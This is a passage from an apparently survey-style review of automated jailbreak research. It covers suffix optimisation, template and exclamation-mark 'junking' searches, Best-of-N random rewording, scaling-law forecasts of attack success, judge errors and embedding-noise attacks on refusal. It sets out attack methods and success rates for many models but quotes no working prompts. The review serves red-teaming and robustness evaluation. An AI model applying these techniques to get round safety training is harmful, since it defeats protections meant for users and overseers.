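A second problem with long suffixes was that, with 60 tokens, the model often began with "Sure" and then answered an unrelated request. The 60-token run had the lowest ASR, although its probability of "Sure" was not the lowest. The search had raised the probability of "Sure", but beyond a certain point that probability no longer tracked the attack's success.

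### A model trained to resist suffixes

R2D2 is a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers trained it to refuse requests with GCG suffixes attached. The training worked against GCG, which succeeded 6% of the time in an earlier test on different requests. It also worked against the standard attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose template succeeded 8% of the time alone and only 12% with random search and a reused suffix.

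They then switched to a template with an invented example of a compliant answer for the model to imitate. This template succeeded 90% of the time without any search, and a search starting from it raised the attack success rate to 100%.

Most of the improvement came from a better starting point. R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts made of a request followed by a suffix, but it was still vulnerable to prompts built in another way. Random search changes a few suffix tokens at a time, so it stays near its starting prompt and could never have turned one template into the other. Its failure from the standard template showed only that it found little nearby. The example-based template was less effective on Llama 2, so it isn't simply a stronger attack. Different models have different weak spots, and an attacker may have to try several starting points before finding one where small changes bring measurable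 improvement.

### Starting from a row of exclamation marks

In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) removed both the template and the request. Their search starts with 100 exclamation-mark tokens and changes them, looking for a string that makes the model begin its answer with a chosen harmful phrase. They call this task junking. In the library example, the reader would type a row of exclamation marks and change them one by one until the chatbot, without being asked a question, began "Sure, the murderer is".

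The search visits the 100 positions in turn. At each position, it tries five random tokens and keeps the best one if it makes the target phrase more likely. It stops after 100,000 evaluations. The four tested models date from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | ASR | Average evaluations per success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 38,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 34,000 |
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,000 |

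These searches are far easier than blind guessing, since there are about 10^450 strings of 100 tokens even with a vocabulary of 32,000, but they are harder than a suffix search that has a good template. Rando and Vaiter conclude that meaningful text in a prompt removes the need for much of the search. The size of the difference in difficulty is uncertain, because their search also uses a longer string, a different judge and a whole phrase as its target instead of one token. The number of evaluations varied by about as much as its average, so some phrases were far harder to reach than others.

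The success rates may be somewhat too high. A judge rated the answers at every step of each run, and the highest-rated one counted as the result. Over thousands of answers, even rare errors by the judge would add up. However, an answer had to get top marks for both harmfulness and staying on the subject of the target phrase.

A junk string contains no request that the model could recognise and refuse, so it isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense. All the information about the desired answer is in the target phrase. The search has to find tokens that make the model produce this phrase. The model then continues from there, though it may still break off and refuse.

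Rando and Vaiter also recorded the best of the five substitutions at each step, even when the search rejected it. This substitution usually scored about as well as the current string. They infer that no single token dominates, and that the landscape is simple enough for small improvements to add up. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best of five changes can be harmless even if most changes do damage. They also found that the models assigned the strings far lower probability than ordinary text, which a filter could use to detect them. They suggest that the strings became effective by accident during training, but their low probability doesn't show where the effect came from.

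### When the score is flat

If nearly every change leaves the score the same, the score gives no basis for choosing one change over another. The reader who can see only whether the chatbot has named the murderer has the same problem.

Attackers who can read only the model's text often face this problem. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a method from 2023, one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt while another rates the answers from 1 (harmless) to 10 (fully harmful). *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues, 2024) plotted these ratings and found them mostly flat. They typically jumped from 1 to 10 in a single step, so the search had no partial successes to build on. The evidence is thin, since the plots cover only two tasks and the models are outdated.

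The score may be flat because of how responses are rated, not because of the model, so Zhao and colleagues go too far when they conclude that optimisation is inherently flawed for this purpose. Suppose a rewording raises the probability that the chatbot begins with "Sure" from 0.1% to 10%. At temperature 0, the chatbot gives the same refusal as before, and the judge gives the same rating of 1, but someone with access to the probabilities would see a hundredfold improvement. A judge can also flatten the score by itself if it is told to give every refusal a 1, as Zhao and colleagues tell theirs to do.

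An attacker with access only to text could in principle estimate whether a change to the prompt makes compliance more likely by sampling many answers at a higher temperature and counting how many comply. But this takes a lot of samples when compliance is rare. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from 0.3% with reasonable confidence would require several thousand answers to each version of the prompt.

Trying more varied starting points is often more efficient. The method of Zhao and colleagues generates prompts that differ as much as possible from earlier ones, then tries a few variations on each. In one test with 24 prompts per request, one starting idea with 23 variations had an ASR of 55%, five ideas with 19 variations between them had 75%, and 24 ideas without variations had 55%. These figures probably come from a small set of requests, since all are multiples of 5%. They fit the finding by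 Xiao and colleagues that ten short GCG runs do better than one long run.

### Does a graded score always help?

A search should work better with a graded score than with a yes-or-no score, as long as the graded score measures real progress. Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) compared the two on four small open models in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding its successful actions. The program chose how to rework a jailbreak template, for example by shortening it or combining it with another, and a language model made the change. The graded reward measured how similar the attacked model's answer was to a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The yes-or-no reward was 1 if the similarity exceeded 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

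| Model | No attack | Yes-or-no reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14% | 32% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16% | 63% | 46% |
| Tiny-aya | 39% | 59% | 49% |

The graded reward was slightly better on the Llama models, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap. The yes-or-no reward was clearly better on Qwen3. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues placed safety filters before and after the models, the graded reward did better in every combination.

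They suggest that yes-or-no rewards fail when successes are too rare to learn from, while graded rewards mislead when similarity is a poor measure of success. The results with filters support this, but the results without them don't fully fit, because Qwen3 refused plain requests about as often as the smaller Llama model did. The comparison also slightly favours the yes-or-no reward, because that reward was nearly the same as the final test. The test counted an attack as successful if the answer scored at least 0.7 for similarity and contained no typical refusal words.

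Some learned attacks require graded scores rather than a simple pass or fail. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) trains an attacking model on pairs of attempts in which one is better than the other. If a judge gives every failed attempt a zero, there are no such pairs for a request on which every attempt has failed. The judge must also give gibberish a low score, because one of the defences the paper attacks makes the target model respond to harmful requests with incoherent text. If the judge rated that text as harmful, the attacking model would learn to produce more of it.

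A score that has stayed flat can also rise suddenly. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model against DataSentinel, a defence against prompt injection. Its early attempts all scored low. Midway through training, it found a few attempts that partly worked, and after that the score rose quickly until the model settled on a precise attack string. Against other defences, the score rose gradually from the start. An evaluator who had stopped while the score was flat would have concluded that DataSentinel withstood the attack.

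Even yes-or-no feedback can be enough for a search to succeed. In February 2026, Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated search that succeeded against deployed safeguards with only this feedback, though it set off very many flags.

### Random combinations against an expert's

Choosing better candidate prompts can make up for a lack of feedback. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2026) tested this on commercial models in July 2026. It used 67 building blocks, such as fictional settings, faked earlier messages, ciphers and follow-up questions, mostly adapted from public sources. These allow more than 100 million valid combinations.

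They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500. They call the random draws "random search", but each draw is independent of the others and of the model's earlier answers, so these are random proposals in the sense used here. The tester's combinations were also fixed in advance, but the tester chose them from experience of what tends to work, which is a kind of feedback from earlier attacks.

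A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, each combination was first tried on 8 requests per area, and testing continued only if at least 4 succeeded.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
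|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also held against every combination.

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations succeeded, compared with 6.3% of random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several areas at once. Much of the difference arose because the expert relied on a few effective building blocks, while the random combinations contained many that made no difference or lowered the chance of success.

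Random draws were nevertheless cheap enough to be a threat. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak this way cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jailbreaks of this kind are therefore not rare for these two models. It can still be difficult to find a jailbreak by making small random changes, because a random combination is a large change to the whole prompt.

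The two susceptible models also had similar weak areas under the random and expert combinations. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten model-area pairings by average success rate, once for each set of combinations, and found a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses as the random draws, but more effectively.

That conclusion is plausible but hard to generalise. Both sets used the same building blocks and spread their attacks evenly over the same 23 basic strategies, so some agreement was likely. An expert free to invent new strategies might have found different weaknesses. The correlation also covers only two models, both easy to break, because neither set contained any universal jailbreaks for the models that resisted.

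### What it means that some models held

If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share of all combinations that work is probably below 0.3%. A set of 100 million combinations could still contain nearly 300,000 universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI estimates that finding one by random sampling, if any exist, would cost more than $14,000.

The scoring may also have hidden some successes. In a sample of 600 hand-labelled answers, the automated judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 24% of the real jailbreaks. If these error rates hold for every combination, one that works on 90% of requests would appear to work on only 69% and fail the 75% threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than they counted, but argue that the ranking of the models would not change.

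More importantly, they left out every method that adapts to the model's answers, because running such a search for thousands of combinations would have been too expensive. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave makes the same point in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, describing the test as deliberately not the hardest possible. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 1,500 fixed attacks of varying quality, but that doesn't show they would withstand an adaptive search.

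In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that a single jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Gemini 4 Neon, both newer models. These figures are averages over individual attempts, so they can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks.

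## How often does repeated random rewording succeed?

An attacker can also ignore feedback and simply make many attempts. Best-of-N jailbreaking rewrites a refused request at random and sends it. If the model refuses again, the attacker rewrites the original request in a new random way, and continues until one try succeeds or N tries have failed. Each random rewrite, called an augmentation, leaves the meaning recognisable. In the library example, the reader would send the question about the murderer thousands of times, each time with different letters capitalised or jumbled.

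### Ten thousand tries per request

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested the method on models from 2024, so their results are historical. They tried up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 harmful requests. The alterations shuffled the letters inside longer words, randomly switched letters between upper and lower case, and occasionally replaced a character with its neighbour in the standard character table. GPT-4o judged the answers, and people reviewed everything it flagged. An answer counted as a success if it gave any information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete.

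Repeated random rewording had an attack success rate of 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 10,000 tries, compared with 0.6%, or one request in 159, when each request was sent once without changes. The rate reached 89% on GPT-4o and rose from 0% to 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many of the successes came early. Sonnet was already at 41% after 100 tries, and going from 100 to 10,000 did not quite double the rate.

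The method also worked on images that showed the request in random fonts and colours, and on spoken requests with random changes of speed, pitch and background noise. It was less effective with images than with text. After 7,200 tries, the attack success rate against GPT-4o was 56% for images and 87% for text.

### Rewriting the request or just repeating it

To check how many requests would have succeeded without any rewriting, Hughes and colleagues also sent each plain request 500 times. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 augmented tries had an ASR of 24%, which was 3.5 times the rate for plain repetition. They report 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Sonnet, or 22 and 3.5 times the plain rates. (They may have swapped these two models, because their cost table gives 66% for GPT-4o.)

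Augmentations also worked at temperature 0, where repeating a plain request hardly helps. After 10,000 tries, the attack success rate was less than one percentage point lower than at temperature 1 on Claude 3 Opus, and 28 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Random sampling therefore can't explain most of the successes.

Still, a prompt that had worked once often failed when it was sent again. Hughes and colleagues resent each successful prompt 100 times. At temperature 1, the prompts worked again 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% of the time on Sonnet. The average over six models was about 29%, though the paper's own summaries give several different averages. At temperature 0, most of Sonnet's successful prompts either nearly always worked or nearly always failed.

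Successful augmentations worked again 46% of the time when repeated, which is low for a jailbreak but high for a random augmentation. Nearly half of the requests that eventually jailbroke Sonnet took more than 100 tries, so a random augmentation of one of these requests probably worked about 1% of the time or less. If all augmentations of a request were equally good, a successful one would work no more often than that when repeated, so many of the successful ones must have been much better than average.

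Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, ran a smaller test on 17 models, which are also outdated. They made 25 altered copies of each of 450 requests by editing, inserting or deleting 5% of the characters. At temperature 0, this raised the success rate by at least ten percentage points on nearly all models, and by up to 11 to 21 points on the safety-trained Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families. Adding a random string to the request helped less, sometimes only half as much. To allow for the judge's mistakes, they counted a request as broken only if the share of its 25 answers that complied exceeded a threshold, which they set using 1,220 human labels.

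At higher temperatures, however, augmentations usually did slightly worse than sending the plain request 25 times. Deleting characters was an exception on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. The overall result seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues, but the two studies used different models, requests and numbers of tries. If a model complies with a plain request fairly often, repeating the request is enough, and typos may only confuse the model. Augmentations can help more when the model almost never complies with the plain request.

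Random changes can also make a refusal more likely. R2D2, the model trained against GCG suffixes, refused more requests as Vega and colleagues attached longer random suffixes. It also refused harmless requests more often, sometimes with the exact refusal sentence from its training.

### Easy and hard requests

If each try at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. With p = 0.1, every ten further tries cut this chance by about two thirds. Yet the attack success rate (ASR) in the experiments rose slowly over thousands of tries. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the mix of easy and hard requests.

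Suppose half of the requests have a 0.1 chance of success per try and the other half have a 0.0001 chance.

| Tries per request | Easy half broken | Hard half broken | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 33% |
| 100 | practically all | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | practically all | 10% | 55% |
| 10,000 | practically all | 63% | 82% |
| 100,000 | practically all | practically all | practically 100% |

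The attack success rate (ASR) levels off at about 50% once the easy half of the requests have succeeded, and rises much further only after thousands of tries. If every request had the average 5% chance of success per try, the ASR would be 99% after 100 tries.

A real set of requests has many levels of difficulty, so the steps merge into a smooth curve. The curve is a power law if the share of requests still unbroken after N tries is proportional to N^(−b), which means that each tenfold increase in tries divides this share by the same number. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent b requires the density of requests near p = 0, where the hardest requests lie, to be proportional to p^(b−1). For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b is 1 and the unbroken share is 1/(N + 1).

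They checked this explanation on the data from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Each request followed its own exponential curve, while the average over requests followed a power law on most models. On Llama 3 8B, the average improved faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the allowed number of tries, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average.

The same requests tend to be hard for different models. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of tries each one took, the rank correlation for most pairs of models was between 0.6 and 0.8.

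### Forecasting from a hundred tries

If the curve has a known shape, a tester can predict the result of many tries from a few. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the first 1,000 text tries and predicted the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were too low for the models that were easiest to break.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the ASR is then approximately

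ASR(N) ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α),

where C depends on both parameters. If n tries have already been made, C drops out:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

For example, suppose half of the requests break within 100 tries and α is 0.4. Ten times as many tries multiply the unbroken share by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4. That leaves 20% unbroken, so the forecast for 1,000 tries is 80%. A larger α means faster progress for the attacker. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

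Feng and colleagues tested the forecast on 159 requests, with three attacks, two models and two automated judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method had an average error of 12.04 points. It assumes each request's true success rate equals the observed rate, so it treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as unbreakable.

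One of the three attacks was random text augmentation. After 1,000 tries per request, it had the following results.

| Model | Judge | Actual ASR | Forecast | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | LLM classifier | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench classifier | 97.6% | 96.4% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LLM classifier | 88.0% | 88.9% | 65.4% |

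Random augmentation still worked on GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model released after the original experiments. With one try, it succeeded less often than an attack that uses a trained suffix generator. By 15 tries augmentation was ahead, and after 1,000 it led by 93% to 75% under the HarmBench classifier.

Any forecast of this kind depends on the assumed distribution of success chances across requests. In the example with two groups, a hundred tries per request would produce about ten successes for each easy request and almost always none for a hard one. Those results would be nearly the same if the hard half had a success chance of 0.00001 per try instead of 0.0001, but the ASR at 10,000 tries would be 55% instead of 82%.

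### Does the curve turn exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that the shape depends on the strength of the attack. They did not reword requests at random. They sampled many answers to the same prompt, either plain or with adversarial text added by GCG or another optimiser, AutoDAN. For plain requests, the unbroken share after k samples followed a power law. With strong adversarial text, it fell faster:

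unbroken share ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

The factor e^(−μk) eventually dominates, and the decline becomes exponential.

In their explanation, if some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. Suppose instead that the adversarial text raises the chance of an unsafe answer to at least 1% for every request. Then, for any request, the probability that a thousand samples include no unsafe answer is at most 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

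*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports that the main trends held for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Short adversarial strings gave a power law and long ones gave an exponential. In Halder and colleagues' online account, the curve for a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law even under attack, while the Llama 3.2 3B curve bent away from it.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* uses another curve, a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off. The paper measures the attacker's computation instead of the number of tries and covers several kinds of attack, so it doesn't directly settle the dispute about random augmentation.

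### The barrier model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed power law and the explanation for the exponential. The alternative is a model borrowed from physics, in which a particle escapes from a trap by crossing a barrier. The chance that one answer to an augmented request is unsafe is

p = e^(−α − η/T),

capped at 1. The terms are as follows:

- **α** is the request's baseline barrier, which is the same for all its augmentations. (This α is unrelated to the exponent used by Feng and colleagues.)
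- **η** is an extra barrier that depends on the augmentation. It follows an exponential distribution with rate β, so its average is 1/β and low values are the most common.
- **T** is the sampling temperature, which changes the effect of η but not of α.
- **The effective barrier** E is −log of the request's average chance of success over all augmentations.

The fitted values for a typical request to Qwen2.5-3B are close to α = 1.8, β = 0.4 and T = 1. With these values, an augmentation succeeds 17% of the time if it has no extra barrier, 1.4% if it has the average extra barrier of 2.5, and 0.04% if it has an extra barrier of 6. Averaged over augmentations, the success rate is 4.7% and E is about 3.1.

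Both α and the logarithm of β follow bell curves across requests. The two means, the two spreads and the correlation between α and log β are five numbers meant to describe a model's behaviour for any number of augmentations and any number of answers to each.

In this model, E also roughly follows a bell curve, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. The unbroken share therefore falls faster and faster on a logarithmic scale, with no fixed exponent. Biroli found such a drift on Qwen2.5-7B, where the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000 under one judge. With an exponent of 0.33, ten times as many tries would cut the unbroken share roughly in half, and with 0.89 they would cut it to about an eighth.

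To test the extrapolation, Biroli fitted the barrier model's five numbers to 100 augmentations of each of 400 requests, then predicted the share of requests that would remain unbroken after up to 10,000 augmentations. The predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average for both Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about 1.7 and 2 for the Beta law. With a stricter judge, the barrier model's typical error was below 10%, and it still did better than the Beta law.

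For this fit, Biroli sampled 300 answers to each of the 100 augmentations. That is 30,000 answers per request, more than the 10,000 in the run the fit was meant to predict. The test supports the shape of the curve but does not show that a tester could use such a fit to sample fewer answers.

The test is also weaker evidence about typed text than about noise, because the long runs added random noise to the embeddings instead of changing typed characters. Biroli checked random typing changes on only one model, with 100 requests and 100 augmentations of each. The barrier model fitted these data well, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points in the ASR, but there was no run of 10,000 to check an extrapolation against. All the models Biroli tested date from 2024.

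### The hardest request in the set

Biroli attributes the exponential part of the curve to the limited number of requests in a test. With P requests, the unbroken share is an average of P exponentials. The terms for easier requests shrink faster, so eventually only the hardest request matters. If each try at that request succeeds with probability q, the unbroken share after a large number of tries N is about (1 − q)^N / P, which is a pure exponential.

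The curve should turn exponential after about 1/q tries, where q is the hardest request's chance of success per try. In Biroli's data for Qwen2.5-3B, the hardest of the 400 requests had a q of about 0.9% under the more lenient judge, which puts the change at about 111 tries. The measured curve departed from the fitted law, and its local exponent rose from about 2 to about 100. When Biroli drew smaller random sets from the 400 requests, their curves turned exponential earlier. This suggests that the exponential comes from the limited number of requests, since a property of the model should not depend on how many requests are tested.

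This doesn't refute Halder and colleagues. Strong adversarial text makes the hardest request easier, so a finite set of requests would turn exponential sooner under attack, as they observed. But it would also turn exponential if μ were above zero. The two accounts differ only for a much larger set of requests, where the exponential would appear later under Biroli's account but not under theirs. Biroli varied the number of requests only for embedding noise, so repeating that test with GCG suffixes would address the dispute more directly.

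In practice, the dispute matters most for tests that extrapolate far beyond their data. A power law fitted to early tries makes an AI model look safer after many tries than the barrier model does, because the real exponent keeps rising.

### What the judges had flagged

The far end of the curve depends on the hardest requests, which is also where a judge's mistakes distort the results most. Biroli ran two automated judges on the same answers from Qwen2.5-3B. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% as unsafe, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. Biroli then labelled 500 answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, and set aside 37 unclear ones. An answer counted as harmful if it gave the requested content, even partly or in a degraded form.

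Only 14% of the answers Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged and 88% of those both judges flagged. But of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, Granite caught 85% and HarmBench only 30%.

On the 20 hardest requests, 95 of the 97 answers that only Granite flagged were harmless. Biroli estimates that Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the answers to these requests. At that rate, a request that the model never truly answers would have a 76% chance of counting as broken after 100 tries, and would almost certainly count as broken after 1,000. Under Granite, all 400 requests broke within 10,000 tries. When only answers flagged by both judges counted, 39 requests stayed unbroken, for an ASR of about 90%. The exponential that began after about 111 tries therefore mostly reflected Granite's mistakes. Under HarmBench, according to the fitted law,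 the exponential would begin after about 20,000 tries, beyond the end of the run.

Multiplying a measured rate by 14% or 79% is not enough to correct it, because the judges also missed harmful answers. Of 96 answers that neither judge had flagged, three (3%) turned out to be harmful. The judges passed 3.8 million of the 4 million answers, so if 3% of those were harmful, they would outnumber the harmful answers among the flagged ones by about four to one. The overall rate of harmful answers would then be about 3.7%, close to Granite's 4.4% even though most of Granite's flags were wrong. This estimate rests on three answers, and the 95% range for the share of unflagged answers that were harmful is 1% to 9%.

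An ASR after many tries can be too high because of false flags or too low because of misses. Hughes and colleagues removed false flags from their results through human review. But their runs stopped at the first flagged answer, so a false flag could end the attempts on a request that might have succeeded later. They say this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off.

### Chance, pockets or scattered successes

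Best-of-N could succeed because every augmentation has a small chance of working, or because a few augmentations work much better than the rest. In the barrier model, the variation in η across augmentations of a request distinguishes these explanations. If η hardly varies, the augmentations are about equally good and success is mostly luck in sampling, whereas if it varies widely, the attacker is mainly looking for a good augmentation.

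Biroli's fitted values suggest that models differ in whether an augmentation that has worked once is more likely to work again. For a typical request to Gemma 2 9B, the average η is about 0.4. By the formula, a random augmentation then works about 5% of the time, and one that has already worked once works again about 5% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average η is about 7, and the rates are about 8% and 33%. These figures come from embedding noise and the lenient Granite judge, so only the contrast between the two models deserves much trust. Sonnet's repeat rate of 46% under random typing looks more like Llama's than Gemma's.

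On Qwen2.5-3B, a linear formula applied to a late activation explained 69% of the variation in success between augmentations of the same request. The activation was computed before the model wrote any of its answer, so how well an augmentation works is largely determined before sampling begins.

Successful augmentations need not lie in a single narrow region. A question of 50 letters can be capitalised in about 10^15 ways. If 1% of them worked, there would be about 10^13 jailbreaks that differ only in their capitals. Hughes and colleagues looked for features that successful augmentations had in common and found none, and the attacked models could not distinguish successful from unsuccessful ones either. This suggests the successes are scattered across the possible rewritings. They may still be close together inside the model, since very different spellings can produce similar activations.

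The share of augmentations that work also depends on the starting prompt, and augmentations that rarely work on a plain request can work fairly often on a longer prompt. When Hughes and colleagues put 100 invented exchanges before each request to Sonnet, Best-of-N needed 274 tries to reach an ASR of 74%, compared with about 6,000 without them. The invented exchanges alone had an ASR of 6.3%.

Biroli also tested whether success depends on the direction of the noise. For 30 requests to Qwen2.5-3B, Biroli used gradients to shift the embedding noise in the direction that most lowered η. The shift was less than 2% of the noise's length, but it raised the success rate from 5.6% to as much as 38%. Shifts of the same size in a random direction left the rate at about 6%. The effect was smaller under HarmBench, where the rate rose from 0.7% to 1.8%.

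The success rate rose steadily with the size of the directed shift but barely changed with random shifts. At least for embedding noise, this fits a broad region with a favoured direction better than tiny pockets. Testing this for typed text would require randomly changing one or two more letters in a successful augmentation and comparing its success rate with that of the unchanged version. Hughes and colleagues sent the same prompt again, which measures only the randomness in sampling.

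## When does random noise inside the model break refusal?

An attacker who controls a model's internals can add isotropic noise directly to the numbers that represent a request instead of rewording it. If the boundary between refusing and complying is flat, this should almost never work unless the noise is very large. But in October 2026, Dubey and colleagues reported that Gaussian noise on the embeddings broke refusal on every request in a standard set of 100, on all six open models they tested. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that random noise misses jailbreaks.

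Most of the models in this section date from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates are outdated. The comparisons between long and short noise, and between random and chosen directions, matter more than the rates.

### A perfect score on six models

The method does not change the wording of the request. The attacker applies noise at every token of the prompt, including those in the chat template, and draws new noise for each attempt.

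Dubey and colleagues counted a request as broken if at least one answer gave even part of the harmful content. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the answers, and the researchers read every one it labelled unsafe. False flags, which distorted Biroli's results, are therefore less of a worry here.

Two of the six models, SmolLM3 and Mistral 7B, complied with at least 97 of the 100 plain requests within 20 tries, which left almost no refusals for the noise to break. The table shows the other four.

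| Model | Plain request, 20 tries | Best rival attack, 20 tries | Noise, 20 tries | Average tries with noise | Most tries for one request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 92% | 100% | 1.8 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13% | 96% | 93% | 9.0 | 160 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 96% | 100% | 1.7 | 14 |
| GLM-4 9B | 56% | 93% | 100% | 1.4 | 8 |

Because the plain requests also had 20 tries each, lucky sampling can't explain the difference between 8% and 100% on Llama 3.1.

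The noise also outperformed two gradient-based attacks. An improved version of GCG broke 44% to 78% of the requests on these four models and took about twelve minutes per request, while the noise usually took less than one. An attack that optimises a suffix of arbitrary vectors broke 58% to 95%. Both attacks could only add a suffix, whereas the noise changed the whole prompt. The gradient attacks may also have been much weaker than they could have been, since the embedding attack that LeVi and colleagues ran on Llama 2 never failed, though it only had to make the model produce a fixed opening phrase.

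### Noise as long as the prompt

On these four models, the noise was between 39% and 220% as long as the prompt's own vector, so it was too large to be a local random probe. These ratios include the padding that fills the unused part of the model's input, so the ratios for the actual words may differ.

Even so, noise of this length moves the prompt only slightly in any one direction. If the prompt and its template have 50 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, noise twice as long as the prompt's vector typically moves the prompt towards a given flat boundary by only 0.4% of that vector's length. A flat boundary would have to be that close for the noise to push the prompt across it regularly.

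The success rates are also too high for a flat boundary, which by the crossing formula allows at most 50%, and only for extremely long noise vectors. If each try succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p tries on average, so an average of 1.8 tries on Llama 3.1 means that at least 56% of tries succeed. Eight of the 100 requests worked even without noise. If each of those took one try, the other 92 took about 1.9 tries on average, which gives a success rate of 53%. The same calculation gives 54% for both Phi-4-mini and GLM-4. The excess over 50% is small enough to be chance, but even a rate close to 50% is surprising, because some of the failed tries produced nonsense instead of a refusal.

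As the noise grew, the share of harmful answers rose to a peak and then fell. For each model, Dubey and colleagues used the noise length at the peak. The peak was sharp on Llama 3.1, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5, and broad on Phi-4-mini. Past the peak, degenerate answers, such as nonsense and endless loops, became increasingly common. Some answers were still refusals even under heavy noise.

If longer noise makes crossing the boundary more likely but a coherent answer less likely, we would expect the rate of harmful answers to peak at an intermediate length. Suppose the boundary is flat, noise of a certain length crosses it 16% of the time, and 95% of the answers remain coherent. The model then gives harmful answers 15% of the time. At twice the length, the noise crosses 31% of the time, and if 80% of the answers remain coherent, the rate rises to 25%. At four times the length, the noise crosses 40%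 of the time, but if only 20% of the answers remain coherent, the rate falls to 8%.

### What the score of 100% leaves out

The first 20 tries with random noise failed on seven requests to Qwen2.5. Dubey and colleagues kept trying until all seven worked, which took up to 160 tries, but they gave the rival attacks only 20. With the same limit, random noise would have scored 93% on that model, behind three of the five rivals. The extra tries may not have been a great advantage, since the rivals make a fixed change and usually got the same kind of answer every time. But an attacker could have varied the rivals' settings between tries.

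Some of the requests for which only noise broke refusal were mild. Of the eight examples in the paper's table, seven asked for personalised medical or financial advice and one asked for an explicit story. Whether a general answer about treating schizophrenia counts as a jailbreak depends heavily on how strict the judge is. The paper also names two serious requests for which no other method worked, one for harassment of a colleague and one for help with a school shooting.

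The result still shows that isotropic noise can find jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 refused 92 of the 100 requests twenty times in a row, and noise chosen without gradients broke its refusal on all of them within 16 tries. It remains unclear whether short noise vectors would have worked, and whether random changes to typed text reach the same places.

### Random and gradient directions at one layer

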